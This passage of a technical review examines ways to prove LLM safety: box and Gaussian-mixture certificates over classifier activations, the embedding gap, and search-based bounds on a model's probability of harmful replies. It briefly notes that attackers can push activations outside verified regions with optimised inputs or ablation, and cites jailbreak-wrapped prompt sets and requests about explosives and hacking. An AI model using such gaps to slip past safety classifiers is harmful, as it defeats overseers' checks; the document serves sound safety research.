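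A box rotated by 45 degrees fits these three points more tightly. Its lowest z is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62, so the proof succeeds. Kezins and colleagues similarly use singular value decomposition to align their boxes with the directions along which the activations vary. They rotate the classifier's weights to match, which leaves every score unchanged and keeps the proof exact.

### Every box contained a counterexample

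The harmful records came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. Kezins and colleagues built the final regions from 10,000 of these records. They tried one box around all of them and, separately, several smaller boxes around clusters.

They also tried two thresholds for each classifier. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between missed harmful records and false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The "pessimistic" threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful test records. The proof failed for all three classifiers, at either threshold and with one box or several, because some points scored below the threshold. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have verifiable safety holes.

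For the single box, this result was certain even without calculating the worst corner, because the box contains all 10,000 records used to build it, including the misclassified ones. Some of these records scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the lowest thresholds were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80, respectively.

Kezins and colleagues present these records as evidence that the counterexamples reflect real mistakes. The records show that the classifiers miss some toxic text, but running the classifiers on the 10,000 records is an ordinary test, and the proof for the single box adds nothing to it.

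The smaller boxes are less clear, because the clustering method can leave unusual records, including the misclassified ones, out of every cluster. But a box with thousands of dimensions would probably fail even if the classifier flagged every record, because its worst corner combines the least favourable value of every coordinate, which no real record does.

That corner can be far below any real value of z, by a rough estimate that is not in the paper. If 4,096 coordinates are independent and normally distributed and contribute equally to z, the lowest of 10,000 real values of z would be about 4 standard deviations below the average, and the worst corner of the box would be about 250 standard deviations below it. With three coordinates, the corner would be less than 7 standard deviations below. The contributions in a real classifier are unequal, which brings the corner closer, but a proof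 over a box is still much more likely to succeed if the box has few dimensions.

The GPT-2 box has a different problem. Its precision on test records was only 56%, so it also enclosed a large share of the harmless ones. A classifier would have to flag those harmless records too to pass the proof, so the failed proof is evidence of a problem with the box more than with the classifier.

### Certificates from Gaussian mixtures

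As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues modelled the harmful activations as a Gaussian mixture, made up of one or more overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed, so each cloud gives a bell curve of z values. The certificate is the share of the combined curves that lies above the threshold. For example, if a single cloud has an average z of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, 84% of it lies above z = 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

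The table compares these certificates with the classifiers' results on the 200 test records. The counts of flagged records follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Classifier | AUROC | Threshold | Harmful records flagged, of 100 | Harmless records flagged, of 100 | Certified share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 (optimal) | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.13 (pessimistic) | 100 | 59 | 100% |
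| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 (optimal) | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.15 (pessimistic) | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.80 (both) | 100 | 3 | 80% |

BERT reaches 100% at the pessimistic threshold, but it also flags more than half of the harmless records there. At the optimal thresholds, GPT-2 has the best certificate although it is clearly the worst detector. BERT flags 86% of the harmful test records but has a certified share of only 55%, so either the test records are easier than the other 10,000 or the bell curve fits badly. For Llama, the mixture also ignores correlations between coordinates, which can make the calculated spread of z too wide or too narrow.

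These certificates are exact statements about the fitted clouds. Counting how many of the 10,000 real records score above the threshold would show how many the classifier catches, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution.

### Why the best detector had the worst box

Before the final proofs, Kezins and colleagues tested how well a box describes harm by building each box from 9,900 harmful records and counting how many of another 100 fell inside. A single box contained 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, even though Llama's classifier had a much higher AUROC. Splitting the Llama records into clusters raised its share to at most 28% and lowered precision from 89% to about 64%.

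These results are consistent because detecting harm and enclosing it in a box are different tasks, as in the first section's example. A classifier adds up thousands of weighted entries, so an unusual value in one of them hardly matters if the others indicate harm. A box, however, excludes a record if even one coordinate is slightly out of range.

A region that constrained only w · x would contain new records far more reliably. But it would define harm by the classifier's own score, so a proof over it could not reveal the classifier's mistakes.

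Kezins and colleagues explain the drop from 83% to 23% by model size. They say the larger model represents harm across a "vast and highly dispersed manifold", while smaller models represent it compactly. If so, harm would become harder to specify as models grow.

The number of coordinates may explain much of the drop without any such difference between the models. The following estimate is also not in the paper. Along one coordinate, a new record is equally likely to take any place in the ranking among N old ones, so it falls between the lowest and the highest with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). If the d coordinates are independent, it lands inside the box with probability

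((N − 1)/(N + 1))ᵈ

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the model family, gives an activation length of 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Kezins and colleagues don't state which size of GPT-2 they used. The small version has 768 entries, according to *Ch 3 — The Embedding Layer*, an online guide to model files. With N = 9,900, the estimate gives:

| Coordinates | Expected share of new records in the box | Observed share |
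|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | |
| 768 | 86% | 83% (GPT-2) |
| 4,096 | 44% | 23% (Llama-3.1 8B) |

The estimate nearly matches the result for GPT-2 and accounts for more than half of the drop to Llama. The remaining difference can't be due to chance, since 23 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 15% to 32%.

A wider spread of activations would not explain it either, because if Llama's harmful activations were twice as spread out in every direction, the box would be twice as wide and would catch the same share. Correlated coordinates would usually raise the share, because out-of-range values would tend to fall in the same few records.

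A more likely cause is the rotation of the box. Kezins and colleagues chose its axes using the same 9,900 records that set its limits, which gives 2.4 records per axis for Llama and about 13 for GPT-2. With so few records per axis, the method finds directions along which those records happen to vary little, and new records vary more. If activations were normally distributed, a new record's squared deviation relative to the old records' variance, averaged over the axes, would be 71% too large for Llama's 4,096 coordinates and 8% too large for GPT-2's 768.

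Their Gaussian mixture without correlations enclosed up to 97% of the new harmful records for Llama. Its boundary depends on the combined deviation over all coordinates, so one slightly unusual value does not exclude a record. This also suggests that the box is a bad shape for thousands of dimensions, whether or not Llama's representation of harm is dispersed. Reducing Llama's activations to 768 coordinates and building the box again would test this directly.

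More data would help only slowly. Even with axes fixed in advance, a box in 4,096 dimensions would need to be built from about 160,000 harmful records to contain 95% of new ones. For a probe with 188,416 inputs, like Anthropic's in the earlier example, a box around 9,900 records would contain almost no new harmful records. In five dimensions, the existing records would be more than enough, but the box might also contain harmless records.

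### What a proof over activations leaves open

Even if a better classifier passed the test and every point of the box scored above the threshold, the proof would not cover kinds of harm that were absent from the records, like the cipher requests in the first section's example. Kezins and colleagues used only toxicity data, and they point out that weapons, privacy violations and self-harm would receive no certificate.

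The proof would also not cover the layers before the last one. It guarantees the right answer if a harmful prompt's activation falls inside the box, but the earlier layers determine where the activation falls. In the Llama test, 77 of 100 new toxic records fell outside the box, although they came from the same collection as the others. An attacker can also move activations outside the box deliberately, with the optimised inputs or ablation described earlier.

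The box also contains points that no text can produce, because a model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, while any box contains infinitely many points. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap in *NLP Verification*. They studied smaller classifiers, including ones that recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. When they drew regions around single sentences, smaller regions were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences.

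Regions built from a sentence and its rewordings did better on both counts. The ideal shape is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, but computing it exactly is infeasible in high dimensions. Casadio and colleagues therefore used rotated boxes, which Kezins and colleagues later adopted.

A proof that covers points no text produces is still valid, because it only covers more than it needs to. But if the proof fails, the result is hard to interpret, because the counterexample may be one of those points. Kezins and colleagues could not turn their counterexamples back into text, so they had to look for misclassified records separately.

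A region can also contain text with the wrong meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model reworded a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which asks something else. If a verified region contains both sentences, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label, which is wrong for the second.

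### Bounding the probability of harmful output

Another approach is to prove something about the text a model writes, using its activations only to guide the search. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt.

All possible replies form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a text is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A separate rule or classifier labels text as harmful or harmless, and text labeled harmful must keep that label whatever follows. A search of the tree adds up the probabilities of the harmful texts it finds. Finding more harmful texts can only raise the total, so the total is always a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply.

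Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of starting its reply with "Sure" and otherwise starts with "I'm sorry". After "Sure", it gives a harmful answer with probability 0.3. A search that explores only the "Sure" branch finds harmful text with a total probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which proves that the risk is at least 3%.

The full tree is too large to explore, so the order of the search matters. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies that an unrestricted model gave to the prompt, and compute a difference-in-means direction at each layer. They give each unfinished text a priority that rises with its probability and with the cosine similarity between its activations and these directions. The search then extends the text with the highest priority.

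If the directions are wrong, the search may waste time and return a bound close to zero, but never one that is too high. Using a latent direction to guide the search is much safer than using it as the specification, because an error in the specification means the proof establishes the wrong property.

The table shows results when the search and random sampling each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The models sampled from their 20 most likely next tokens at temperature 1.0 (lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly).

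| Model and request | Harmful share in random samples | 95% interval from sampling | Guaranteed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive for peaceful use | 0 | 0 to 0.284 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive for a bomb | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosive for a bomb | 0 | 0 to 0.068 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, robbing a bank | 0.025 | 0.0006 to 0.131 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
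| Llama 3.1 8B, hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 0.100 | 0.027 to 0.235 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The method is most useful when harmful replies are too rare to appear in a small sample. For the bomb request to Llama 3.2 3B, it proves a risk of at least one in 2.5 million, where sampling found no harmful replies. When harmful replies are common, the proven bound can be far too low to be useful. In the Wi-Fi example, one in ten sampled replies was harmful, but the guaranteed lower bound is tens of trillions of times smaller than the lower end of the sampling interval.

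The bounds also depend heavily on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.2, the bound for the bomb request to Llama 3.2 3B was 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹.

### Proving that a prompt is safe

A lower bound on risk can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtains one by also recording text that turns out to be harmless. In the example, suppose the search has confirmed harmless replies with a total probability of 0.91 and harmful replies with a total probability of 0.03. The remaining 0.06 is unresolved, so the risk is between 3% and 9%.

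Their search always extends the most probable unfinished text and does not use a latent direction. They call a prompt risky if the model violates the rule with probability above 10%, and safe otherwise, so a prompt certified as safe may still produce a violation up to one time in ten.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared *BEAVER* with their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search, using 50 prompts per task. On prompts designed to produce toxic text, *BEAVER* certified 47 as risky for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 20 for the search. For Qwen3 4B, it certified 22 as safe and 8 as risky, compared with 6 certified as risky by the search. *BEAVER* also certified more prompts as risky in a test of insecure code.

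Searching by probability alone may therefore work as well as using a latent direction, or better. The comparison does not settle this, because the methods differ in other ways and Wadhwa and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Nazeri and colleagues compared their search only with random sampling, so their results do not show how much the direction contributed.

Proving that a refusal is safe can be hard because a model can phrase it in many ways, each with a small probability, which leaves much of the total probability unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 301 cases in which a reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request before answering, and could certify the answer as safe in only one. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and longer replies require more computation.

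Both methods cover one prompt at a time. Wadhwa and colleagues extend theirs by drawing 300 prompts at random from a large set in which jailbreak instructions surround the requests. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the toxicity prompts in that set are risky for Gemma 3 12B, compared with at least 14% for Qwen3 4B. These figures do not cover attacks outside the set.

Bounds on text use the probabilities that the complete model assigns. Unlike boxes, they therefore leave no layer unverified, and every harmful reply they find is text the model can write. They do not require harm to have a low-dimensional description, but they need a definition of harmful text, and errors in that definition weaken the guarantee.

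For the explosives requests, Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three acids. One reply they found listed glyceryl trinitrate as an ingredient of nitroglycerin, but the two are the same substance, so the recipe was useless. Their test would also miss a harmful recipe that described the acids in other words.

Wadhwa and colleagues used a toxicity classifier instead, and the results depended on its threshold. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number certified as risky for Llama-3.1 8B from 243 to 201. All of these certificates are valid, but each threshold defines "toxic" differently.

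A linear probe applied to each reply could define harm instead. The certificate would then bound the probability that the model writes a reply the probe flags. This would require only a direction that separates harmful from harmless text, not a region that encloses all harmful text, but the bound would not cover harmful replies that the probe misses.
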